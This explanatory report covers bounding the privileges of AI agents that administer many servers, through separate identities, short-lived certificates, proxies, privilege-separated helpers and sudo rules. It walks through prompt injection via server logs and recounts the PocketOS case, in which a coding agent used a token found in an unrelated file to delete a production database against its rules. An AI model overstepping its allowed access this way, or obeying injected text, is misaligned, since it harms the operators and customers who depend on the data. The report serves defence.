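# Bounding the privileges of AI agents that operate across multiple hosts

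## Accounts, privileges and agents that reach several machines

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions by calling tools. Companies have begun to use agents for system administration, the daily work of installing updates, restarting stopped programs and finding out why a machine is slow. Much of that work needs administrator rights, often on many machines at once. If the agent makes an error, or an attacker hijacks it or steals its credentials, the damage can then reach every machine it manages. How much power a program should hold is an old question in computer security, and it now applies to agents.

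Such agents are already on sale. Microsoft's *Bringing AI-Powered SRE to Your On-Premise Server Estate For Unifying Ops*, from October 2026, describes one that monitors Windows and Linux servers in a customer's own data centre, diagnoses faults and plans patches. It can also make changes where the customer allows it, and it includes human approvals and an audit trail. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that such agents help smaller teams find root causes and patch faster.

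The example from here on is a company that runs an online shop on 40 servers, web-01 to web-40, all running the same web service. Each server is a host, meaning one physical or virtual machine with its own operating system and accounts. An agent on a separate management machine keeps the service patched. When a security fix comes out, the agent checks which version each host has, installs the new package, restarts the service, reads the log to see whether the service came back, and moves on to the next host.

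### Accounts, keys and tokens

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly from the account the program runs under. *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (Ylonen, Turner and colleagues, 2015), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes user accounts, which correspond to people, from service accounts, which run application software. On web-17, the shop's web service has a service account that can read the shop's files and little else. A service identity is an account or credential that belongs to a program rather than a person. Principal is a broader term for any person, program or agent that can hold permissions and be identified in a log as responsible for actions.

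The web service's account cannot install a patch, because that requires root, the administrator account on Linux and Unix. An intruder in the root account can generally read, change or destroy the data of every other account, alter the operating system, hide back doors or leave the machine unable to start. For this reason most organisations forbid direct logins as root. Administrators instead log in under an ordinary account and use sudo, a program that runs a command as root if a configuration file on the host permits it. The file can permit every command or only a short list of exact ones. Suppose the agent logs in to each host as `patcher`, an ordinary account with some sudo rights (the case for giving an agent its own identity comes later).

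The agent logs in to web-17 from the management machine using Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for running commands on a remote host over an encrypted connection. An SSH key has a private half, called the identity key, which stays on the connecting machine, and a public half, which the administrator of web-17 records as an authorized key for one account. Anyone who holds the identity key can then log in to that account and do whatever the account is allowed to do. People usually keep an identity key on a smartcard or protect it with a passphrase. An automated job has nobody present to type a passphrase, so its key is usually stored unencrypted in a file.

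Administrators can attach two limits to an authorized key. A command restriction lets the key run only one command, and a source restriction makes it work only from certain network addresses. In an example from Ylonen and colleagues, a key works only from the address 1.2.3.4 and only prints the date, after which the host closes the connection. They recommend both limits for automated access. In 2015, they found that some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or even millions of keys for automated access. Many of these keys granted far broader access than the work needed, and a sizable share opened root or other sensitive accounts.

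Part of the patching job happens away from the hosts. Before it restarts web-17, the agent has to tell the load balancer, which spreads customers' requests over the 40 servers, to send nothing there for a while. It does this through the hosting provider's programming interface (API), using a secret string called an access token. Unlike an identity key, which never leaves the machine that uses it, a token is sent with every request, and anyone who sees it can normally use it. A token's scope determines what it can reach. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes three kinds of token at the hosting company Railway: an account token reaches everything a customer has, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or even one environment within it, such as testing or production. OAuth, another route, lets a user grant chosen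 permissions to an outside application.

### From text to a running process

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model emits a structured request for one of them, and other code, usually the developer's, runs the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process. A tool call is such a request, naming an operation and giving its arguments. The harness is the program around the model that receives its tool calls and carries them out or rejects them.

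A restart on web-17 goes like this:

1. The model emits a tool call for the operation `restart_service` with the argument web-17.
2. The harness checks that the operation is on its list and that web-17 is a valid argument. It may also wait for a person to approve.
3. The harness starts an SSH client, which connects to web-17 with the identity key for `patcher`.
4. The SSH server on web-17 looks up the key and applies any command and source restrictions.
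5. A process starts under the `patcher` account and invokes sudo, which consults its own rules.
6. The restart runs as root. Its output goes back to the harness, which adds it to the text the model reads next.

Something outside the model can refuse a request at steps 2, 4 and 5. The harness can do this in several ways. For example, OpenAI's interface lets a developer restrict the model to a subset of its tools, and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an approval policy that pauses a call until someone accepts it. The checks at steps 4 and 5 have the advantage of running on the host, so a thief who copies the identity key and bypasses the harness still has to pass them.

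In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) call for deterministic checks outside the model, rather than relying only on training or instructing it to refuse. They point out that a checker that correctly denies 99% of unauthorized requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find, that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that nobody can prove a model will always apply a rule. They also warn that checking only the tool call can leave gaps if the call carries too little meaning.

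Anthropic publishes a ready-made tool definition for running shell commands. If the patching agent uses it, the harness receives a line of code and has to work out whether that line restarts a service or downloads a script that wipes the disk. A custom `restart_service` tool has only 40 valid arguments, and all it can do is restart a service. However, Anthropic has trained its models on the ready-made definitions and reports that the models use these more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

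### Four questions about each command

When a command to restart the shop's service arrives at web-17, four questions arise: who sent it (authentication), whether anyone changed it on the way (integrity), whether it is new or a copy of a command the host has already carried out (freshness), and whether it is allowed to run (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access.

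A command can come from the right sender and arrive unaltered but still be a replay, a valid old message, such as yesterday's restart, that somebody recorded and sent again to repeat its effect. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early remedy for passwords that an onlooker might see, in which the user carries a list of passwords and crosses each one off after a single use. Even a fresh and genuine command may ask for something the sender isn't authorized to do. A direct SSH connection authenticates both ends and detects altered or repeated traffic within a session, but it restricts what the sender can do only as far as the administrator has configured it to.

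Authorization also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The system checks a request against the rules in force, so it can authorize an action that no person wanted.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder advise writing those rules according to the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

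"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists two other principles alongside least privilege. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object and treating remembered results with caution, because they go stale when someone's authority changes. Fail-safe defaults make everything inaccessible until a rule permits access. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block legitimate work, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access can let it through unnoticed. Failing closed applies the same principle to breakdowns, so the system refuses an action when it cannot complete a check.

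The patching agent's job is fairly easy to specify. On each host, it must read the installed version and one log, install one named package from one named source, and restart one named service. The rule that permits the installation has to name the source because package installation scripts run as root, so an agent that could install any package would effectively have root access.

Permissions for most agent work are harder to set in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a developer can settle an app's permissions once, while an agent's task changes with each new instruction. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a code repository, which requires write access to one comment box, and then to summarise the same issue, which requires no write access. Similarly, if the shop's staff ask the patching agent why the checkout page is slow, nobody can list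 beforehand which files it will need. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) offers a partial solution, in which the agent plans first and the component that executes the plan gets only the tools for its current step. A component that is adding up costs has a calculator but cannot send email. Under this design, the patching agent would have no restart tool while it reads logs.

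### Four threats

An agent can do serious damage by mistake, without an attacker. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports founder Jer Crane's account. The agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for Railway's entire API, and the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the token had the widest scope available and that the API treated the request like any other. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the API had no such window until Railway added one after the incident.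 Railway recovered the data.

The rules allowed the deletion in that case, and nobody had forged, altered or replayed anything, so only a narrower rule or a delay would have helped. Crane said in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". The equivalent on the 40 servers would be a faulty patch that the agent installs on all of them before anyone checks the shop.

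Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Del Rosario and colleagues list web pages, PDFs, emails and API responses as places where such text can be hidden. The patching agent reads a log after every restart, and web servers log the addresses that strangers request, so anyone on the internet can get a sentence into the text it reads. Any resulting command comes from the real agent and uses its real key. Unlike with a mistake, an adversary chooses the action, can choose the most harmful one the permissions allow, and can try again if the first attempt fails. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents need to follow some of the instructions they come across, such as a tool's documentation, so filtering out all instructions would not work. They analyse 11 real attacks on agentic systems and identify a breach of least privilege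 in several, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot and the coding agents Devin and Cursor.

A compromised host is one whose operating system an intruder controls. The intruder can switch off the checks on that machine, read any keys and tokens stored there, and falsely report that a patch succeeded. How far the intruder can go from there depends largely on the host. The management machine holds the private half of the agent's key, while web-17 holds only the public half, which can't be used to log in to other machines. Ylonen and colleagues call it pivoting when an attacker moves from host to host using keys found along the way, and judge that in many organisations an attack could spread to most servers once it had reached the first few. They advise against accounts that both accept key logins from other machines and hold keys to further ones. An intruder on web-17 can also try to reach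 other machines through the agent, which will read whatever the intruder writes in the log.

An attacker on the network, or on a relay that forwards commands from a sender to the hosts that run them, controls the path between two uncompromised machines. In *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, Arkko (2020) quotes the traditional assumption of internet protocol designers that the end systems are intact, while the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read any message or remove it undetected. Arkko and Farrell (2021) argue in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* that protection against compromised endpoints is often necessary as well. A network attacker can do little to a direct SSH connection except delay or cut it. If the encrypted connection ends at a relay, however, whoever controls the relay can see the commands and alter, withhold or repeat them,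 unless the commands carry their own protection.

These threats call for different defences. A cryptographic signature on each command stops a relay from changing it, but a hijacked agent will sign the attacker's command with a genuine key.

### One root key or forty narrow permissions

Suppose the company gives the agent a single identity key that opens the root account on all 40 servers. This is quick to set up, but a wrong command in a loop, an injected instruction or a stolen key file can each cause root-level damage on any of them.

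Now suppose each host has its own key for `patcher`. The key works only from the management machine's address and starts only one script, which installs the approved version of the shop's package and restarts the service. A thief with one of these keys can only patch one server and restart its service, and only from that address.

If administrators leave copies of a shared root key on all 40 of a company's servers so that the servers can reach one another, a break-in on any one gives access to all of them. If each server has a 1% chance per year of a break-in, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The company should then expect an average of 40 × 0.33, or about 13, compromised servers a year. With separate keys and no copies, the figure is 40 × 0.01, or 0.4. Break-ins are equally common in both cases, and the 33-fold difference comes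 entirely from how many servers each one exposes. These figures are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, because identical servers have identical flaws and one unpatched flaw may let an intruder into all 40 even if their keys are separate.

Even with narrow permissions, an intruder on the management machine or a hijacked agent can run the script on every host, because that machine has to hold all 40 keys. Installing an approved package does little harm, but restarting all 40 hosts at once takes the shop offline. Preventing that requires a limit across hosts, such as allowing no more than four to be out of service at a time. The load balancer, or another service that receives every request, has to enforce the limit, because no single host has information about the other 39.

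Managing forty keys also takes more work than managing one. Ylonen and colleagues know of organisations that spend person-years annually setting up access by hand. They warn that administrators who do this sometimes put a key on the root account by accident, and that the key can go unnoticed there for years. Automating the job is sensible, but a system that can install and change keys on all 40 hosts is worth as much to an attacker as the single root key was.

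## Giving the agent its own low-privilege identity

Narrow permissions are most useful when only the agent uses the account that holds them. If an engineer or a backup job also uses the `patcher` account, somebody will eventually give it the extra permissions that the engineer or job needs, and the log on web-17 will no longer show who restarted the service. So a company has to decide which account the agent will use before it decides what the agent may do.

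### Four arrangements

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out letting an agent use a person's login. The agent inherits everything the person can reach, and nobody can distinguish its actions from the person's afterwards. After a fault, the company has to replace the person's password, keys and tokens, which interrupts that person's work, and work out which of the day's commands came from the agent. Sharing a login is the easiest arrangement and often happens by default, because a program that an engineer starts on a laptop runs under the engineer's account and can read the same files, keys and saved tokens.

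A shared service account works even at night, when nobody has logged in. *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), from the identity software vendor Okta, describes teams that give an agent such an account, or a shared API key, and leave the credential in a configuration file. The account needs every permission required by any of the programs that use it. If the shop's patching agent shares an account with a backup job, the agent can read the customer database that the job backs up. The log records only the account, so it doesn't show whether the agent or the backup job acted. Revoking the credential to stop the agent also stops the backups.

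An agent with its own identity has an account and credentials that nothing else uses, with permissions for its job. Thakker recommends this for work that belongs to the business as a whole. His example is an agent that sorts support tickets. It can read the queue but can change only a ticket's labels and where the ticket goes.

Microsoft has built a version of this into Entra, its system for managing accounts and permissions. Entra blocks agent identities from holding the Global Administrator role, and even an administrator cannot consent to an agent having full control of all user accounts. Microsoft describes the remaining roles as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator and Windows Update Deployment Administrator, so a company can still give an agent a great deal of power over its mail or PCs. A separate identity doesn't automatically make the logs clear either. By default,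 according to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs list agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users, so an investigator has to look up each identifier to find out which ones are agents.

When the agent does a task for one person, Thakker would keep the agent's separate identity and attach that person's identity to each request. The logs then contain both names. After a fault, the company can disable the agent or withdraw only that person's permission to use it.

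| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the logs show | What to revoke after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | Everything the person can reach | The person | The person's password, keys and tokens |
| A shared service account | Everything that any user of the account needs | The account | The shared credential, which stops every program that uses it |
| Its own identity | What administrators granted for its job | The agent | The agent's credentials |
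| Its own identity with the person's attached | What both the agent and the person may do | The agent and the person | The agent's credentials, or that person's grant to it |

Under any of these arrangements, revoking a hijacked agent's credentials may not be enough. Thakker points out that the agent may have written the attacker's instruction into its memory or a shared configuration file, where the next session will pick it up. Recovery therefore requires cleaning everything the agent could write to.

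### Only what both may do

When an agent works for a person, it may perform only the operations that the agent and the person are each allowed to perform. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this intersection the effective permission.

Suppose the patching agent is allowed to read logs and restart the service on all 40 hosts, while a trainee is allowed to read the same logs but restart the service only on web-01 to web-04. When working for the trainee, the agent can read all the logs but restart the service only on those four hosts. If the trainee asks it to restart the service on web-17, the request fails, even though the agent does this on its own whenever it installs a patch there. A senior administrator is also allowed to wipe disks, but the agent isn't, so it gains no extra privileges when working for her.

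The rule keeps the agent from becoming a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Without the rule, the trainee could have any of the 40 hosts restarted by asking the agent.

Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives an example in which two separate checks limit what an app can do for a user. Alice wants an app to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. OneDrive checks whether the app has permission to read files on Alice's behalf and whether the file is in Alice's own drive. The file opens only if both checks pass. Railway, the hosting company, limits outside applications in a similar way. If an application asks for administrator access to a workspace but the user is only a member, the token gives the application only a member's access.

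The rule applies only when the agent acts for a person. Microsoft calls delegated access a poor choice for automation that runs without a signed-in user, so the shop's nightly patch run would use the agent's identity alone. The harness has to keep acting for a user separate from acting as the agent. Otherwise, the agent could retry the trainee's failed request under its own identity and bypass the rule.

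It also does not protect against a bad action that both parties are allowed to perform. While the trainee is logged in, an injected instruction to restart web-02 passes both checks. Thakker therefore separates permission to propose infrastructure changes from permission to apply them. The agent may write a change and run a trial plan, but the change must pass the same review as an engineer's before it is applied. A later section covers the further problems that arise when one agent passes work to another.

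### A just-in-time session

The agent's key to web-17 works all year, so a thief can use it at any time. If patching takes three minutes a week, the agent needs the key less than 0.1% of the time. Just-in-time access replaces this standing permission with access granted for one session when the agent needs it.

Okta built a working demonstration in which a security analyst asks an agent to investigate a production server. It ran as follows:

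1. The analyst logs in with a second authentication factor.
2. The agent exchanges evidence of that login for a token containing both the analyst's identity and its own, using a standard OAuth procedure called token exchange.
3. Okta's access system checks the token against its policy on which agents may reach this class of server, and under what conditions.
4. The system issues an SSH certificate for this session and creates a temporary account on the server.
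5. The agent connects through a gateway, the only network route to the production servers. The decryption happens at the gateway, so the agent never holds a readable credential.
6. When the session ends, the system removes the temporary account.

Getting from the analyst's browser to a command line on the server took 37 seconds. The agent's first command found a reverse shell, a program that connects outwards to give an intruder control. Okta logged seven linked events for the session, each with the analyst's identity.

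The SSH certificate in step 4 replaces the authorized key, which an administrator would have to copy to every host and later delete from each one. Instead, every host trusts a single certificate authority, a signing key that the company guards closely. The authority signs a short statement containing the agent's public key, the names it may log in under, and a start and end time. When the agent connects, web-17 verifies the signature, compares the times with its own clock and lets the agent in, even though nobody has installed the agent's key there. The certificate can also carry the command and source restrictions that administrators attach to authorized keys.

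An OpenSSH user certificate lists login names, not machines, so limiting one to a single host takes extra configuration. The company can put a name such as `patch-web-17` in the certificate and configure only web-17 to accept that name for the `patcher` account. If all 40 hosts instead accept the name `patcher`, a certificate meant for one host works on all of them until it expires.

An OpenSSH server checks a certificate's end time only at login, so an open session can continue after the certificate expires unless something cuts the connection. A background process can outlive the session, and so can an extra key that the agent added to another account. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's signing key can issue valid certificates for all 40 hosts.

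In Okta's demonstration, sudo rules on the server limited the agent to read-only investigation, since a certificate's dates and names don't determine which commands the agent can run as root. In testing, the model reliably refused requests to read the file that holds the server's password hashes. A request to analyse a map of a process's memory sounded more like normal forensic work, and after a few attempts the model agreed to try it, but the sudo rules blocked the command. Okta was testing its own product and doesn't report the number of trials, so the result is weak evidence of how often models agree to such requests. It does show that a check on the host can block a command after the model's own judgment has failed.

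HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* describes a similar session with Boundary, the company's access product. An agent investigates a web service that won't start because its configuration file has "not-a-number" where a port number belongs. Boundary creates a new account for each session, with a name that includes the operator, the agent and the time. The agent diagnoses the fault under one account and, after the operator types "yes", repairs the file and restarts the service under another.

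HashiCorp stresses that neither the operator nor the agent ever sees the SSH credential, but this does not protect secrets that the agent can read after logging in. The agent found the fault by printing the service's configuration file with root rights, and companies often keep database passwords in such files. An intercepted short-lived credential can also cause damage until it expires, although HashiCorp claims it cannot. The agent at PocketOS needed nine seconds to do its damage.

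### Proving which program is asking

An agent that starts unattended can't log in with a password and a phone as a person would, so it has to prove its identity to the certificate authority another way. If it uses a secret stored in a file, the company has only replaced one file that can be stolen with another.

Workload identity addresses this problem by identifying a program from where and how it is running. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which the SPIRE software implements. Under SPIFFE, the patching agent might have the name `spiffe://shop.example/patching-agent`. A SPIRE component on the management machine first proves which machine it is running on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider or with a security chip. The harness then requests an identity through a local connection, without presenting any secret. The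 SPIRE component finds out from the operating system which process made the request, which account it runs under and which program file it started from. If these details match an entry that the administrators registered earlier, the harness receives a certificate. The certificate is valid for one hour by default, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. A service that issues SSH certificates can accept this certificate as proof of identity.

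This removes the long-lived secret from the disk. It establishes that the request came from the registered harness, which is still true if the agent has been prompt-injected. Two agents in the same process share an identity, so a company that wants to tell them apart has to run them in separate processes. An intruder with root access on the management machine can start a process that matches the registered description and obtain a genuine certificate for it.

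### Proxies that add the credential

Many services require a fixed API key with every request and don't accept certificates or short-lived tokens. Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep such a key from the agent. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy, which runs elsewhere, adds the key and forwards the request.

When the harness asks the shop's load balancer to stop traffic to web-17, the proxy attaches the access token to the request. The token never enters the text that the model reads or the files that the agent can open, so an injected instruction cannot make the agent post it on a public web page. But an injected instruction to stop traffic to all 40 servers would still work. The proxy would add the token to all 40 requests, and the shop would go offline even though nobody stole the token.

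Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions." He wants the proxy to identify each agent separately, give each only the access it needs, and forward requests only to an approved list of destinations. He also criticizes proxies that pass the caller's token to the next service, because an attacker can steal it at any service that receives it, and proxies that use one credential for every agent, because the agents then look alike in the logs. He considers it another mistake to keep the vault of secrets on the same host as the agent, since this only moves the secrets to another place on that host.

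How long a credential lasts is a separate choice from whether the agent holds it. Thakker prefers short-lived credentials that the agent never holds, with the proxy fetching one for each call. If an agent does hold a short-lived token, he advises checking for a refresh token alongside it, which can obtain new tokens and so amounts to a long-lived secret. He would also tie the token to the machine that requested it, so that a copy won't work on another machine.

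### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident is a real failure against which to test these arrangements. The founder's and the hosting company's accounts of it differ in substance as well as tone.

Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April 2026, a day after the deletion, while the data was still missing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit the credential mismatch and searched for a token that would let it delete a volume. It found the token for managing web domains and sent it to Railway's API in a single request with the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

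According to Crane, the backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. His customers were car-rental firms. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

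Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user requested them, but it ran one anyway.

In Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice of scope obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. He says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion had spread to the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen even though they still existed.

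Crane said on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Cooper likewise says it took 30 minutes from the time he connected with Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April, so PocketOS went without its recent data until the weekend even though the repair was quick.

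Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively root, but Railway's *Public API* lists a project token that works in only one environment. Crane still has a point about what a token can do within its environment. In *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a forum post from September 2026, the customer 0xsikipon reports that even a project token can delete volumes. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, from August, another customer, dimau, asks for a read-only token and learns that Railway has none. Crane could have chosen a token that reached less of his company's data, but apparently not one that could only manage domains.

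Cooper described the deletion route as a legacy endpoint, an older part of the API. It affected at least one customer besides PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asks for help with a volume that disappeared on 13 April, 11 days earlier, and a Railway employee replies that API deletion is immediate and permanent, as the API documentation warned. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the 48-hour window for the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

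### What would have prevented it

When the agent called Railway with an account token, it was in effect using a person's login, and Railway could not tell from the token that an agent was calling.

A separate identity would have prevented the deletion if it had applied on the developer's machine as well as at Railway. A new Railway token for the agent would not have been enough, because the agent could still have found the old one on the disk. The agent also needed its own operating system account, or a disposable environment, from which it could not read the developer's other files. Thakker's policy for coding agents includes this, and it also blocks access to files that normally hold secrets, even inside the project folder. Blocking files by name could still miss a token in an unexpected place, so deleting old tokens matters too.

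With that separation in place, a project token for staging would have been enough for the task. The agent might still have deleted a staging volume, but Railway should have refused a request to delete one in production.

Attaching Crane's identity to the agent's requests would have put Crane's name in the log but added little protection. Crane owns the company and is authorized to delete its production database, so any limit on the agent had to come from the agent's own permissions. Just-in-time access would also have helped, because a domain-management token that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time the agent found it.

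A credential proxy would have kept the token off the disk, but its rules would have had to check the body of each request and allow only named operations. Railway's API receives every operation, from adding a domain to deleting a volume, at a single web address, so a proxy that checks only the destination can't tell them apart.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connector, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for chosen projects. He writes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue", but this is true at most for requests that go through the connector. The PocketOS agent found a token and called the API directly.

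The 48-hour delay would have let Crane restore the deleted volume himself without waiting for Railway, though customers would still have lost service for a while. It works whichever identity the agent uses, but it does not help with actions that cannot be delayed or undone, such as sending customer records to an outsider.

### How common excess permissions are

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) suggests that many companies give AI systems too much access. Teleport, which sells software for controlling such access, commissioned telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 people responsible for infrastructure security at organisations with 500 or more employees. Seven in ten said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get, including 19% of the whole sample who said significantly more.

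Teleport found that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems reported an AI-related incident, against 17% of those that gave their systems only the access they needed. Teleport presents this as 4.5 times fewer incidents, but the figures count organisations that reported at least one incident. They also seem to include suspected incidents. If the two groups make up 70% and 30% of the sample, the overall rate is 0.70 × 76 + 0.30 × 17, or about 58%, which is close to the survey's total of 59% (35% with confirmed incidents and 24% with suspected ones).

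A gap of 59 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the smaller group had only about 60 organisations. But the survey recorded access and incidents at the same time from the same people, so it can't establish which came first. A company that has had an incident usually investigates, and may discover only then that its AI system had too much access. Companies that use AI more heavily probably give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport itself suggests that financial firms, 84% of which reported an incident, may be further along in adopting AI.

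These comparisons do not establish what causes incidents. In the same survey, organisations that were confident in their use of AI had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest, but becoming less confident would be unlikely to halve a company's risk. Teleport calls excess access the most predictive factor it found, but it reports only simple comparisons between groups, without adjusting for how much AI each organisation used or for what. To measure the effect of narrower permissions, researchers would have to restrict access for one group of agents, leave it unchanged for a comparable group, and count confirmed incidents in both.

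## Keeping root access in a separate program on each host

The patching agent has its own account and a short-lived certificate, but it still needs root on web-17 to install a package. If the company gives `patcher` broad sudo rights, a hijacked agent will also have root. The company can instead put the few operations that need root into a privileged helper, a small program that has elevated rights and performs a fixed set of operations for programs that lack those rights. The SSH server that the agent logs in through already works this way.

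### How OpenSSH divided its server

In early versions of OpenSSH, a free and widely used implementation of SSH, the server process behind each connection held root rights for as long as the connection lasted. It needed them for only a few jobs, such as checking passwords and opening a terminal for the user. The same process also decoded everything that strangers sent over the network, so a programming error in the decoding code could give root to someone who had never logged in.

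In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split this process in two, a method called privilege separation. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account and has an empty directory as its entire file system. A privileged parent process, the monitor, waits for the child's requests. Each request consists of a length, a type number and some data. The monitor has a table of the request types it accepts at each stage.

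A login works like this:

1. The child asks the monitor to sign the key exchange, which proves the server's identity to the client. The monitor returns a signature but never the private key, and it accepts this request only once before login.
2. The child passes on the login name, and the monitor looks it up.
3. The child passes on the password or the proof that the client holds a key. The monitor checks it and remembers the result.
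4. If the check succeeded, the monitor starts a new child under the user's own account.

If the child makes a request that the table doesn't allow at that stage, the monitor shuts down. An intruder who has taken over the child can't get past step 3 by reporting a successful login, because the monitor relies only on its own check.

That intruder can still open network connections from the server, use up its memory and processor time, and send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor. Provos and colleagues therefore kept the number of valid requests small and recommend auditing the interface carefully.

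After the split, 68% of about 26,000 lines of code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of new programming errors would therefore no longer give an attacker extra privileges. This roughly assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Better evidence comes from five real flaws, all of which privilege separation contains. Three had let attackers become root, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code would have covered, and the other two came to light later. The change made almost no difference to speed, with an uncompressed login taking 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

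Many AI agents have no such boundary. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw that people install on their own computers. The components that read the model's output, load add-ons and check permissions all run with the full rights of the user who started the agent, so a flaw in any of them can expose everything that user can access. The paper collects 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. Such flaws therefore seem common, though the count partly reflects how many people have been looking for them.

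### The same division on the 40 servers

On web-17, the `patcher` account serves as the unprivileged child. It can read the installed version without root rights, and also the service's log if an administrator gives it read access. A helper owned by root accepts two requests, one to install the approved release of the shop's package and one to restart the shop's service. The other 39 hosts have the same arrangement.

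Provos and colleagues designed their boundary to contain programming errors, but it works equally well against prompt injection. Whether a bad request comes from a bug, a mistake or text an attacker planted in a log, the agent can only get the helper to perform one of the two operations.

The operations the helper allows can still do some harm. A hijacked agent could restart the service over and over, so the helper should refuse a second restart within, say, ten minutes. The helper also doesn't protect against malicious packages, so anyone who can get a malicious release approved and published controls every host that installs it.

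### Sudo rules

The company needs some way for `patcher` to start the helper as root, and sudo is the usual one. Debian, in its copy of the manual for sudo's rule file, gives the structure of a rule as who, where, as whom and what. A suitable rule would be:

`patcher ALL = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/patch-helper ""`

The sudoers rule lets `patcher` run one helper program as root on any host that has the rule. `NOPASSWD` is necessary because nobody is present to type a password. The empty quotation marks forbid any arguments, so the helper has to read the request from its input, where it can check every part. Sudo can also limit a rule to a range of dates and stop a command that runs too long.

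It is easy to write a sudo rule that allows too much. In an example from the manual that Arch Linux publishes, an administrator wants operators to be able to print the system's message logs and ends the file name with a wildcard to cover older logs. Sudo matches the arguments as one string, so the wildcard also matches a space and a second file name, which lets an operator print the file that holds the password hashes. Regular expressions, a stricter kind of pattern that sudo has supported since version 1.9.10, can prevent this by excluding spaces. Sudo (2022) recommends them for this reason, but notes that they are hard to read and debug.

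Another common mistake is to permit every command except those on a list, such as shells. A user can copy a shell to a file with a different name and run that, so the manual calls such exceptions advisory at best. Permitting a text editor or a program for viewing long files can also give the user a root shell, because many of these programs can start one. Sudo can block a permitted program from starting others, but the program still runs as root and may be able to overwrite important files. For editing, the `sudoedit` tool is safer because it runs the editor under the user's own account on a temporary copy and then updates the real file.

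Sudo can also check a program against a stored fingerprint before running it. Debian warns that this check may fail if the user can write to the program file, because the user can replace the file after the check but before the program starts. Root should therefore own the helper and its directory, and `patcher` should have no write access to either.

OSAPI's *Agent Hardening* shows how much a real set of rules can allow. OSAPI is software for managing Linux hosts, and its "agent" is a conventional background program without a language model. It can run under an ordinary account, which is an improvement on running everything as root, and it uses sudo only for operations that change something. But the recommended rules contain wildcards that let the account do all of the following as root:

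- install any package
- change any user account
- change the owner of any file
- run a shell on any text that starts with the word `echo`

Each of these is enough to take over the host. Someone who can change user accounts, for example, can add their own account to the administrators' group. The rules still guard against some accidents, because a command outside the list fails, but they would not stop an attacker who controlled the account.

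### SSH forced commands

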